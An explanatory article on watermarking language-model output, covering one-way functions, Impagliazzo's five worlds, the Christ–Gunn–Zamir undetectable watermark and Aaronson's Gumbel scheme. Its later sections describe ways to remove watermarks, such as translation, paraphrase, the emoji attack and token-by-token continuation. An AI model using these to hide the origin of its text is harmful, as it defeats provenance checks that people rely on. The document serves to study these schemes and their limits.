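# Do watermarks for AI-generated text depend on one-way functions?

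## One-way functions, the five possible worlds, and how text is watermarked

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a language model builds into the model's output so that a matching program can later distinguish that output from other text. Because the pattern is in the choice of words, it survives copying and pasting, unlike a label in a file's header. Watermarking is one kind of provenance scheme, a method of recording or recovering where a text came from. Other kinds include signed metadata and stored logs of a model's answers.

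The usual alternative to watermarking is a detector that looks for patterns typical of machine-written text. Such detectors come with no guarantee, become less reliable as models write more like people, and have already led to false accusations against students. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) presented a watermark and proved that nobody without the secret key can notice it, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

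### How a language model picks its words

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A much simpler program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. In Christ and colleagues' formal account, the model is deterministic, so all the randomness in a response comes from the draws.

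Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's choice of tokens is. If the software draws a token to which the model gave probability p, the token's empirical entropy is −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is one half and about 0.014 bits when p is 99%. The empirical entropy of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, and its average over all the responses the model might give is the Shannon entropy. A watermark depends on the model having more than one plausible token to choose from. When a model has to recite the alphabet, its response has almost no entropy, so nobody can watermark it without changing it.

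### Putting a key behind the draw

The simplest way to watermark text is to bias the choice of each token. A secret hash function maps every token to 0 or 1, and the software favours tokens that map to 1. The detector counts the 0s and 1s, which are about equal in ordinary text, and looks for an excess of 1s. However, the bias makes half the vocabulary likelier than it would be under the model's own probabilities, and a user with enough samples can notice.

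Christ and colleagues begin instead with a method that does not change the model's probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, 0 and 1. (The method also works for larger vocabularies, since about 17 binary digits are enough to encode any GPT-4 token.) The operator generates a secret list of random numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in advance, each uniform between 0 and 1. At position j, the model gives token 1 some probability pⱼ. The software writes 1 if uⱼ is at most pⱼ, and 0 otherwise. Because uⱼ is uniform, it writes 1 with probability exactly pⱼ. To a user without the list, the response has exactly the same distribution as it would under ordinary sampling.

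The detector has the list and the text. It does not have the prompt, so it cannot recompute the probabilities, but it has no need of them. At each position it adds ln(1/uⱼ) to a running score if the text has a 1 there, and ln(1/(1−uⱼ)) if the text has a 0. In text that has nothing to do with the list, each term averages exactly 1, since the integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to 1 is 1. In marked text a 1 tends to turn up where uⱼ is small, and a small uⱼ makes for a large term. The integral of ln(1/u) from 0 to p is p − p ln p, and adding the matching piece for the token 0 gives an average of

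1 + ln 2 · H(pⱼ)

where H(pⱼ) is the entropy of that draw in bits.

If the model is evenly split between two tokens at each of 1,000 positions, unmarked text scores about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, and marked text scores about 1,693, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the model instead puts 99% on one of the two tokens at every position, the entropy per position falls to about 0.08 bits and marked text scores about 1,056. Unmarked text scores that high by chance roughly one time in 25, so a detector strict enough to rarely flag unmarked text would miss most of the marked text.

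The problem with this scheme is that the list must be as long as the text, and the operator can use it only once. With a fixed list, the sampling has no randomness left, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets exactly the same answer. A service that answers millions of prompts would need a fresh list for each, and its detector would have to search through all of them. It would be far better to use a short key and a function that turns the key and a label into numbers that look random. Cryptographers can build such functions from one-way functions.

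### Easy to compute, hard to reverse

This field defines "easy" and "hard" in terms of efficient algorithms. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³. It may use randomness. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient, and neither are many that take far fewer. For example, the method for the logic puzzle 3-SAT that OpenAI released in October 2026 is faster than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0, but it still needs far more than polynomial time, according to the bound Lance Fortnow gave in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

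Attackers can succeed by luck, so cryptographers also define which probabilities of success are small enough to ignore. The definition uses a security parameter λ, which in practice is roughly the length of the key. A probability is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(λ) for all large enough λ. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not, because an attacker could expect to succeed after about λ¹⁰ attempts, which still counts as efficient.

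A one-way function is a function f that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on random inputs with more than negligible probability. Inversion can be described as a game in which a referee picks x at random and gives f(x) to an attacker, who wins by finding any x′ with f(x′) = f(x), even if it isn't the original x. A function that sends every input to zero is therefore not one-way. Its output reveals nothing about x, but the attacker can win with any input. The requirement that inputs be random matters even more, because a function that is hard to invert in only a few rare cases is useless for making keys, since almost every key would be among the easy cases.

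Multiplication is the textbook candidate for a one-way function. A computer can multiply two primes of a thousand digits each in an instant. Recovering the primes from the product is called factoring, and the best published algorithms for ordinary computers need more than polynomial time to do it. The inputs have to be large primes of similar size. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, and an attacker can then answer with 2 and half the product.

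Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, and the newest worry is AI. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, no company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, the widely used encryption system that depends on factoring, according to Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), whose headline makes a much stronger claim than its text. If factoring turned out to be easy, multiplication would no longer be a candidate one-way function. Whether one-way functions exist would still be an open question, since cryptographers have other candidates that don't depend on factoring.

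### From one-way functions to numbers that pass for random

A watermark needs a large supply of random-looking numbers. A one-way function only makes a single input hard to recover from its output, but two theorems, both decades old, together show how to use such a function to generate those numbers.

The halfway point is a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function yields such a generator. The idea starts from the fact that f(x) may reveal most of x but not all of it. Goldreich and Levin had shown that no efficient algorithm, given f(x) and a random subset of the positions in x, can do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing whether the number of 1s in those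 positions is odd or even.

If f is a permutation of the strings of each length, meaning that no two inputs share an output, the rest of the proof is short. For random x, f(x) is also uniformly random, so f(x), the subset and the extra bit together look random, and they are one bit longer than x and the subset. Repeating the construction gives as many extra bits as needed. A general one-way function can send many inputs to the same output, in which case f(x) is not uniformly random. Most of the proof deals with correcting this, by running many copies of the function and passing the results through random hash functions.

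A generator outputs one long string, so a detector that needs the billionth number may have to compute all the earlier ones first. A pseudorandom function avoids this. It is a keyed function whose outputs no efficient algorithm without the key can tell from true randomness, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build one from any generator that doubles the length of its seed. Their construction is a binary tree with the key at the root. Applying the generator to the value at each node gives the values of the two nodes below it, with the left half of the output going to the left node and the right half to the right. An input such as 0110 specifies a path down the tree (left, right, right, left), and the function's output is the value at the end of that path. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but computing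 any one of them takes only 128 applications of the generator. An attacker who makes polynomially many queries reaches only polynomially many nodes, and if the attacker could tell the values at those nodes from random ones, the same attack could be used to tell the generator's output from random.

One-way functions can also be built from pseudorandom functions. Using the key as the seed and writing out the function's first few values gives a pseudorandom generator, which is itself a one-way function. An algorithm that could invert the generator would distinguish its outputs from truly random strings, because it would find a seed for the outputs but fail on nearly all random strings, which have no seed. So pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do. Building a pseudorandom function from a one-way function is slow, so working systems use a fast cipher or hash function that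 its designers believe to be pseudorandom.

Much of everyday cryptography also depends on one-way functions. With a pseudorandom function F and a shared key, a sender can encrypt a message by picking a random label r, adding F(r) to the message bit by bit, and sending the result along with r. The recipient recomputes F(r) and subtracts it. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that one-way functions are also necessary for this and many other tasks, so secret-key encryption exists exactly when one-way functions do. The one exception is the one-time pad, whose key is as long as everything the parties will ever send. It needs no assumption, and the watermark with the secret list closely resembles it.

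One-way functions are also necessary and sufficient for digital signatures, as John Rompel proved in 1990. A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a message. Necessity is the easier direction to prove. The public key is a function of the random bits used to generate the key pair, so a forger who could invert that function would obtain a working private key.

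### Impagliazzo's five worlds

To explore what would follow if one-way functions did not exist, Impagliazzo (1995) described five possible worlds in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. Each was consistent with everything then known, and they are still the standard classification. The worlds differ in how hard the problems in NP are. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution, and P is the class that an efficient algorithm can solve. Impagliazzo illustrated the differences by adapting the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge on the clever pupil. Grouse needs problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers Grouse can later present to the class.

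In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something just as good is true, such as a fast algorithm with coin tosses for every problem in NP. A computer can quickly find any solution that it can quickly check. It becomes routine to find optimal circuit designs, mathematical proofs of reasonable length and programs that learn a task from examples. Grouse cannot stump Gauss. Codes cannot protect secrets, because breaking a code is as easy as writing it, and people can identify themselves over a network only by some physical measurement. To show that we live in Algorithmica, someone would have to produce an efficient algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP.

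In Heuristica, some instances of NP problems are hard, but finding them is also hard, and every NP problem is easy on average for any source of instances that a computer can sample from. Grouse might need a week to come up with a question that takes Gauss more than a day. This kind of hardness doesn't help cryptography, because honest users would have to spend about as much effort making up their secrets as eavesdroppers spend breaking them.

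In Pessiland, some problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. Impagliazzo thought it the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a program that turned random bits into a hard problem and its solution. Without one-way functions, Gauss could invert the function from bits to problem, find bits that produce the same problem, and run the program on them to get the solution. Pessiland has a few consolations, including a general method for learning how an unknown program behaves by observing its inputs and outputs. Levin had also constructed a function that is one-way if any function is, so an efficient method for inverting it would prove that no one-way functions exist.

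Minicrypt, which comes after Pessiland, is the first of the five worlds in which one-way functions exist. They make possible pseudorandom functions, signatures, and private conversation between people who already share a short key. Grouse can now pose a hard problem with a known answer by picking x, announcing f(x), and asking for an input that produces it. However, two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a line that others can hear, so there is no public-key encryption. Showing that the real world is Minicrypt would require proving that some function is hard to invert and also finding a way to break every conceivable protocol for agreeing on a secret in public. Impagliazzo saw no clear way even to start on the second task.

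Cryptomania has public-key encryption as well. Any protocol for agreeing on a secret in public implies a one-way function, so everything possible in Minicrypt is also possible here. The usual tools make far more possible too, such as secure electronic voting and anonymous digital cash. Grouse and the rest of the class can agree on a problem by talking in front of Gauss, and only Gauss will be unable to solve it. Impagliazzo thought, based on what was known in 1995, that this world was the closest to the real one, but he warned against treating the question as settled. Every public-key system then known was a variant of RSA, Rabin's system or Diffie–Hellman, and they would all be broken if someone found fast ways to factor and to compute discrete logarithms. Researchers have since found other kinds of candidate public-key systems. Fortnow wrote in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), on Computational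 Complexity, that most computer scientists would say we live in Cryptomania or Minicrypt.

### Why P ≠ NP is necessary and not sufficient

If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions. The lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) give the argument. To invert f at y, one can guess an x and check whether f(x) = y. Checking is easy because f is easy to compute, so the search is an NP problem, and if P equals NP, an efficient algorithm can solve it. One can find x a bit at a time by asking whether some x that starts with 0 maps to y, fixing the first bit accordingly, and moving on to the second.

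A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist, because the real world could still be Heuristica or Pessiland. P ≠ NP means only that every efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances, while a one-way function must be hard for every efficient algorithm to invert on nearly all instances. Even if problems are hard on average, one-way functions also require a way to produce hard problems together with their solutions. In the comic dialogue *Every call* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point to an imagined newsletter writer who supposes that a proof of P ≠ NP would show all encryption to be secure.

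A real event prompted the dialogue. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, verified in the proof checker Lean, that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on Computational Complexity, Fortnow ranked the proof as the year's most important result in the field so far. It doesn't help with general computation, though. Fortnow still puts P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine", and a proof that one-way functions exist is even further off.

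### The properties a watermark may have

The word "secure" can refer to at least six different properties of a watermark. A scheme can have some of them without the others, and they do not all depend on computational hardness in the same way. All are defined in the same setting, in which one procedure generates a secret key, a second uses the key to write marked responses, and a detector takes a text and outputs yes or no.

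A watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after many queries of its choice. In the definition of Christ and colleagues, the attacker can freely query the original model and a second model, which is either the original again or the marked version, and must say which the second one is. The attacker's probability of answering "marked" may differ only negligibly between the two cases. An undetectable watermark therefore causes no loss of quality that a user could efficiently test for, since such a test would reveal the watermark. The detector must rely on a secret key, because otherwise anyone could use it to tell the two models apart.

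Distortion-freeness is weaker than undetectability. It requires only that a single response, averaged over the random key, have the same distribution as the unmarked model's. The scheme with the secret list is perfectly distortion-free, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. But it is not undetectable if the operator reuses the list, since sending the same prompt twice exposes the watermark. The literature uses the two terms inconsistently. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), for example, uses "distortion-freeness" for a version of undetectability that suits detectors with a public key.

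Soundness protects people who write their own text. For any text fixed before the key is drawn, the probability that the detector flags it as watermarked is negligible. This guarantee covers text written independently of the key, but not imitations by someone who has studied marked responses.

Completeness guarantees that the detector almost always flags marked text with enough entropy. Christ and colleagues set an entropy threshold that depends on the length of the response, and allow only a negligible probability that a response exceeds it and still escapes detection. They measure the entropy of the actual response rather than the model's average, because a model with high average entropy can still produce a particular response with very little. A stronger version of completeness applies to any long enough passage cut from a response.

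A watermark is robust if the detector still finds it after a stated amount of editing. The amount has to be limited because a user who rewrites everything removes the mark along with the text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness against an efficient attacker who can request marked responses and run the detector. The attacker wins by producing a text that the detector rejects even though the text contains a sufficiently long passage close to one of those responses.

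Unforgeability means that nobody without the secret key can produce new text that passes as marked. It matters to a company that doesn't want strangers to pass off their own text as its model's output. This property is in tension with robustness, because if the mark survives light editing, anyone can change a few words of a real response and the result will still pass. "New" text therefore has to be defined as text that differs from every genuine response by more than the amount of editing the scheme tolerates.

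Undetectability, unforgeability and this version of robustness concern what efficient attackers can do, so it is natural to look for a hardness assumption behind them. Soundness, completeness and distortion-freeness are defined by probabilities, without an attacker, but a construction can still rely on a hardness assumption to achieve them. Christ and colleagues first analyse their main scheme with a truly random function in place of the keyed pseudorandom function. They then restore the pseudorandom function and rely on its security to show that soundness, completeness and undetectability still hold.

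## The Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark: undetectable text from any one-way function

A pseudorandom function can replace the long secret list with a short key. If F is the function with the key built in, the software can use F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on as its random numbers, so one key is enough for a response of any length. But every response would use the same numbers, so repeated prompts would expose the watermark. To avoid this, each response needs its own label r, and the software can use F(r, 1), F(r, 2) and so on.

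The detector needs the label too, but it has only the text. If the label is a counter, the operator's servers have to keep it synchronized, and the detector has to try every value the counter has ever had. A long random label needs no counter, but printing it in the response would reveal the watermark. Christ and colleagues solved this by using the opening of the response as its label.

### Writing marked text

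The scheme works on tokens encoded as binary digits. The model supplies probabilities for whole tokens, and the software converts these into probabilities for each digit in turn. Suppose the only plausible tokens are "hill" (code 00, probability 50%), "road" (01, 25%) and "stairs" (10, 25%). The first digit is 1 with probability 25%. If it is 0, only "hill" and "road" remain, and the second digit is 1 with probability 1/3. The probability of "road" is therefore 75% × 1/3 = 25%, the same as the model assigned.

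The software then writes the response as follows:

1. It draws each digit with true randomness, according to the model's probabilities. After each draw it adds −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability the model gave to the digit that came up.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, it stores all the digits so far as the seed r.
3. At each later position j, it computes u = F(r, j), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

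The text before the total reaches λ is not watermarked, and its length depends on how predictable it is. If the response ends before then, none of it is watermarked.

The running total lets the scheme work with any model and any prompt. The watermarking program gets the probabilities from the model, so it can wait until the text contains enough entropy. Steganography, the older study of hiding messages in innocent-looking text, faced a similar problem. Its programs could usually only sample text, without access to the probabilities, so they had to assume that the text always contained enough entropy.

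### Finding the mark

The detector has the key and the text, but it doesn't know where the seed ended, so it tries every possibility. For each i, it treats the first i digits as the seed and computes the numbers u for the remaining digits. It then adds up the score from the secret-list scheme, which is ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) for a 0. If the text has L digits, the detector flags it when any of these totals exceeds

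(L − i) + λ√(L − i).

Only the right guess about the seed recovers the numbers that the software used. A wrong guess produces numbers unrelated to the text, so the total looks like that of unmarked text.

Marked text scores higher by the same amount as in the secret-list scheme. When u has nothing to do with the text, ln(1/u) and ln(1/(1−u)) each follow the exponential distribution with mean 1. In marked text, a 1 can appear only if u is at most p, so its score is at least ln(1/p). The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that if such a variable is known to be at least some value, the excess over that value is also exponential with mean 1. A marked 1 therefore scores ln(1/p) plus an ordinary unmarked score, and the same argument applies to a 0 with 1−p in place of p. Averaged over the model's choices, this extra score is the entropy in nats, the unit that uses natural logarithms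 (one bit is about 0.693 nats).

Suppose 400 binary digits follow the seed, and the model makes each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Unmarked text scores 400 on average. Each term has a variance of 1, so the standard deviation is √400 = 20. Marked digits each score an extra ln 2 on average, so marked text averages 400 + 400 × 0.693, or about 677, with the same standard deviation. The gap is almost 14 standard deviations. Unmarked text would exceed a threshold of 540 less than once in 400 million times, and marked text would fall below it less than once in ten trillion. Even if the detector tried 1,000 seeds at equally strict thresholds, it would flag fewer than three unmarked texts in a million.

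The threshold in the proof is much stricter. With λ = 128, it is 400 + 128 × 20 = 2,960, so the published detector would miss this text. Text made of fair-coin digits would need to be about 34,000 digits long for its average score to reach the threshold. The proof uses loose bounds that hold for every λ, and an operator could make the detector far more sensitive by setting the threshold from the exact distribution of scores for unmarked text.

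### The game and the theorem

In the undetectability game, the operator draws one key and keeps it throughout. The attacker D queries the original model and a second model, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 for "marked" or 0 for "original". As a formula, the scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

| Pr[D outputs 1 with (original, original)] − Pr[D outputs 1 with (original, marked)] | is negligible in λ.

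Christ and colleagues point out that access to the first model adds nothing in principle, since an attacker might already have a copy of it. D can submit any prompts, however contrived, including a thousand requests for the same text or a request for a text with only one correct wording.

The main theorem states that, for any language model, this scheme is undetectable and sound. It is also complete for responses whose empirical entropy is at least

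(4 / ln 2) · λ · √L bits,

where L is the number of binary digits in the response. The requirement grows with √L because random fluctuations in the score do too. The entropy of ordinary prose grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a long enough text will meet the requirement. But "long enough" can be very long: with λ = 128, a text of fair-coin digits meets it only at about 546,000 digits.

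Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme whose entropy requirement doesn't grow with the length of the response. The software draws whole responses until F maps one to an output that begins with b zeros, and the detector checks for those zeros. This marks every response with more than 6λ bits of entropy. But b has to be small. With b = 10, the software needs about a thousand draws per response, and the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,024. Making false alarms negligible would take more than polynomially many draws, and the outputs of F are only guaranteed to look random to programs that run in polynomial time. In 2023 it was an open question whether any undetectable scheme could have both negligible false alarms and an entropy requirement that doesn't grow with length.

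### Where the one-way function enters

The proof of undetectability has two steps, and only one of them needs a hardness assumption.

In the first step, Christ and colleagues replace F with a truly random function, which gives an independent random number for every new input. When the attacker sends another prompt, the software draws a new seed with exactly the distribution it would have under the original model. If that seed has not appeared before, the random function gives fresh numbers for the rest of the response, which then also matches the original model's distribution exactly. The attacker can learn something only if a seed repeats.

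An attacker can't force the software to repeat a seed by pasting an old response into the prompt and asking the model to copy it, because the software measures entropy under the current prompt. If the model is nearly certain to copy the old text, each digit adds almost nothing to the entropy total, and the software doesn't stop at the old seed. It stops at a given string only if the model gives that string a probability of at most 2^(−λ) under the current prompt. After t − 1 responses, the chance that the next one repeats a seed is therefore at most (t − 1) · 2^(−λ).

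Over q responses the chances add up to at most about q²/2 · 2^(−λ). With λ = 128 and a billion responses, that is less than one in 10²⁰. Slides by Christ and colleagues show an essay with a seed of only 40 bits, which is fine for an illustration, but with a million responses the bound is already close to one half. The bound depends on how many responses the attacker sees, not on how much computing power the attacker has.

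In the second step, they put F back. Suppose an efficient attacker D could distinguish the scheme that uses F from the one that uses a truly random function. Then one could test whether an unknown function is F with a random key or truly random by running the watermarking software with that function, letting D query the result, and reporting D's answer. This test is efficient, so if it succeeded, F would by definition not be pseudorandom.

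This is the only place where the proof of undetectability uses a one-way function. Any one-way function is enough, because any one-way function yields a pseudorandom function, and the scheme doesn't need the kind of structure that public-key encryption uses. Conversely, a reusable undetectable watermark with a short key requires one-way functions. But an operator has to choose a particular F, and if it turns out to be breakable, that system loses its guarantee even if other one-way functions exist.

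### What does not depend on hardness

The soundness argument is mostly a calculation about sums of exponential variables. For a fixed text and a truly random function, the chance that the score passes the threshold is at most (4/5)^λ for each possible seed, so the chance of a false alarm is at most L · (4/5)^λ. With λ = 128 and a text of 100,000 digits, this is about one in 25 million. This bound holds whether or not one-way functions exist.

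Christ and colleagues do use the security of F to transfer the result to a short key. If a fixed text set off the detector much more often with F than with a random function, running the detector on that text would efficiently tell the two apart. Soundness depends on F's security more weakly than undetectability does. An attack on F would remove this proof of soundness, but it wouldn't by itself make the detector flag innocent writers' text. That would happen only if F's outputs correlated with the words of people who had never seen the key.

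The completeness proof has a similar structure. For any marked response, the score after the seed is the empirical entropy in nats plus a sum of ordinary exponential variables, so the calculation again needs no assumption. The proof subtracts up to 2λ bits of entropy for the seed and shows that the score from the rest of the response almost always exceeds the threshold.

The need for entropy doesn't depend on hardness either. Suppose a scheme often marks responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy. Each such response has a probability of at least 2^(−t), so there are at most 2^t of them, or 1,024 when t = 10. A user can estimate how often each one appears by sending the prompt many times. Since the detector almost never flags unmarked responses, a scheme that often marks these must noticeably change their frequencies. The test takes a number of queries exponential in t, and it works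 in any of Impagliazzo's five worlds.

High average entropy doesn't guarantee that most of a model's responses can be watermarked. Christ and colleagues imagine a model that almost always ends its response immediately but occasionally writes a long random string. If it writes 100,000 random digits 1% of the time, its average entropy is over 1,000 bits, yet no sound and undetectable scheme can watermark more than about 1% of its responses.

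### Why undetectability protects quality

A company will not want to adopt a watermark that makes its model worse. An undetectable watermark can't measurably lower the quality of the text, because any efficient test that picked up the drop could serve as a successful attacker in the game.

Suppose the original model answers 80% of the questions on some test correctly and the marked model answers 79%. An attacker could put 100,000 questions to each of the two models in the game. A one-percentage-point difference would be more than five standard deviations, so the attacker could nearly always tell whether the second model was marked. If the scheme is undetectable, the original and marked models' scores can therefore differ only negligibly. The same applies to tests of code, translation or factual accuracy, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

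It also applies to measures that compare many responses. A user who asks for 50 possible shop names wants variety, but a scheme that reuses a fixed list of random numbers could return the same name 50 times. An undetectable watermark can't do this, because an attacker could detect it by counting the repeats.

The guarantee doesn't cover measures of quality that use the secret key. For example, a reader who dislikes text with a high detector score will dislike watermarked text. By any other measure, the text keeps its quality even if the operator later publishes the key, although the watermark is then no longer undetectable.

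### Aaronson's earlier scheme

Scott Aaronson had designed a simpler watermark while on leave at OpenAI, and announced it in November 2022. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the software chooses each token using a pseudorandom function of the last few tokens, so the detector can recompute the function's values from the text. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

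Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about risks from AI. For every token i that could come next, the software feeds the function the previous four tokens and the candidate itself, and gets a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives token i probability pᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, their values are about 0.46 and 0.35, so the software picks the likelier token. If the second number were 0.95, its value would be about 0.60 and the software would pick the unlikely token. Taking logarithms shows why the rule gives the right probabilities overall. The software picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ, and the chance that event i comes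 first is exactly pᵢ. The scheme is usually called the Gumbel watermark because the rule is equivalent to adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities.

The detector adds up ln(1/(1−r)) over the tokens in the text. On unmarked text, each term is exponential with mean 1, as in the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme. *Permute-and-Flip* (2024) shows that the total for n unmarked tokens averages n − m, where m is the number of earlier tokens the function uses, because the first m tokens lack the full context needed for scoring. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for detection grows as 1/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token, so text with half the entropy must be four times as long. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) replaced the score with a test that is in theory more efficient on the same marked text.

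In the interview, Aaronson said that a user would have to break the pseudorandom function to notice the watermark. This is true only if no four-token context repeats, because the function always gives the same numbers for the same context. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) states that the method samples exactly from the model's distribution only at contexts that haven't appeared before.

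Suppose a user asks for 100 coin tosses, each written as "The coin came up heads" or "The coin came up tails", and every word is one token. The same four tokens precede every result, so the software uses the same two numbers 100 times. If the model gives each result a probability of one half, all 100 tosses come out the same. An attacker can win the undetectability game even more simply, without attacking the pseudorandom function, by sending one prompt twice. The two answers are identical because, as *MirrorMark* (2026) notes, the response is deterministic for a given prompt and key.

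The Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme passes both tests. Once it has a seed, it gives F both the seed and the position, so each toss gets a new number. A second request for the same prompt almost certainly produces a different seed. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) describes the scheme as a version of Aaronson's that uses earlier tokens with enough entropy to avoid repeated inputs. Aaronson could make repeats rarer by using a longer context, but editing would then destroy the watermark more easily. He could also make responses vary by mixing in some truly random choices, but this would weaken the signal.

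OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson wrote that the company worried, among other things, that customers who disliked watermarking would switch to a competitor.

### Editing destroys the seed

The long seed makes the Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark undetectable but also fragile. If someone changes one word in the seed, the detector computes F from the wrong input, and every number it gets is unrelated to the text. In the version with a single seed, replacing a word in the opening or cutting the opening off can therefore remove the whole mark.

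Christ and colleagues partly fix this with a second version that divides the text into blocks. The software generates the first block without a watermark and uses it as the seed for the next. Once that block has enough entropy, it becomes the seed for the following block, and so on. The detector checks every possible position and length for two neighbouring blocks, so it can recognise an intact excerpt from the middle of a response. The required entropy doubles, to (8 / ln 2) · λ · √L bits for an excerpt of L digits. The version published in 2024 numbers positions from the start of each block, because the detector can't determine from an excerpt alone how much text came before it.

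An editor can still remove the mark by changing one word in every block, since each change spoils the seed for the next block. With λ = 128 and fair-coin digits, the proof's blocks are about 136,000 digits long, so a few scattered changes can be enough. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, describe the scheme as not robust to attacks that edit the text. In Aaronson's scheme, by contrast, replacing one single-token word affects at most five terms of the score. The short context that makes Aaronson's watermark detectable also helps it survive light editing. Later schemes built on pseudorandom codes are undetectable and resist editing, but they need stronger assumptions.

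Some attacks defeat both schemes. A user can ask for the answer in French and run it through a translation program, or have a weaker model paraphrase it. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words and then deletes the emojis, so no run of consecutive tokens from the model's output survives.

Christ and colleagues also prove that no undetectable watermark can resist every efficient attack. Their attack works when users can specify how a response begins and have the model continue from there, as OpenAI's Playground allowed in 2023. A user requests a response, keeps only its first token, asks the model to continue from that token, and repeats this for each new token. This defeats the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme because the software starts collecting a new seed with each request and has to draw the first token from the model's original distribution. The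 theorem covers every undetectable scheme, because a noticeable change in the distribution of any single token would reveal the watermark. The resulting text is distributed almost exactly like the original model's, so a sound detector won't flag it. The attack takes one query per token, and each query has to include all the text so far. Christ and colleagues calculated that, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token response would cost about $960 this way, compared with $0.48 for the marked version.

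## Why a reusable undetectable watermark needs one-way functions

Any one-way function is enough to build the Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark. Conversely, if an undetectable watermark can mark many responses with one short key, then one-way functions exist. A design can therefore avoid assuming one-way functions only by giving something up, such as the short key. The proof combines a search over all possible keys with a theorem from 1990, but an older result about hidden messages already contains most of the idea.

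### Hidden messages and short keys

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described steganography as a problem for two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are planning an escape. A warden reads every letter they send each other and will put them in solitary confinement if anything looks like a code. Encrypted letters would look like code, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford made this precise in the 2009 version of *Provably Secure Steganography*. They describe innocent communication as a channel, which gives the probability of each text Alice might send next, given what she has already sent. The warden knows these probabilities and can even choose the messages Alice hides. The scheme is secure if no efficient warden can tell her texts from ordinary samples of the channel. Hopper and colleagues proved that, for anyone who can sample from the channel, secure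 steganography exists exactly when one-way functions do.

In the proof that one-way functions are enough, Alice and Bob share the key to a pseudorandom function F that outputs a single bit. To send a bit, Alice draws an innocent text and sends it if F maps it to that bit. Otherwise she draws a second text and sends it regardless of F's output. If F were truly random, the text she sends would have exactly the channel's distribution. Yet F maps it to the intended bit about three quarters of the time, provided the channel seldom produces the same text twice. Alice sends each bit many times, and Bob takes the majority of F's outputs.

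The other direction depends on the key being much shorter than the message. Suppose Alice uses a 128-bit key to hide a random message of 128² = 16,384 bits. Each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys decodes her text to one message, so someone who has the text has at most about 128 bits of uncertainty about the message. If the text is innocent and the message is chosen separately, all 16,384 bits of uncertainty remain. The pair (Alice's text, message) therefore has far less entropy than the pair (innocent text, message), unless the texts themselves differ in entropy. But if Alice's scheme is secure, no efficient warden can tell the two pairs apart. A distribution has false entropy if no efficient observer can tell it apart from one with more entropy, and cryptographers know how to turn false entropy into a pseudorandom generator.

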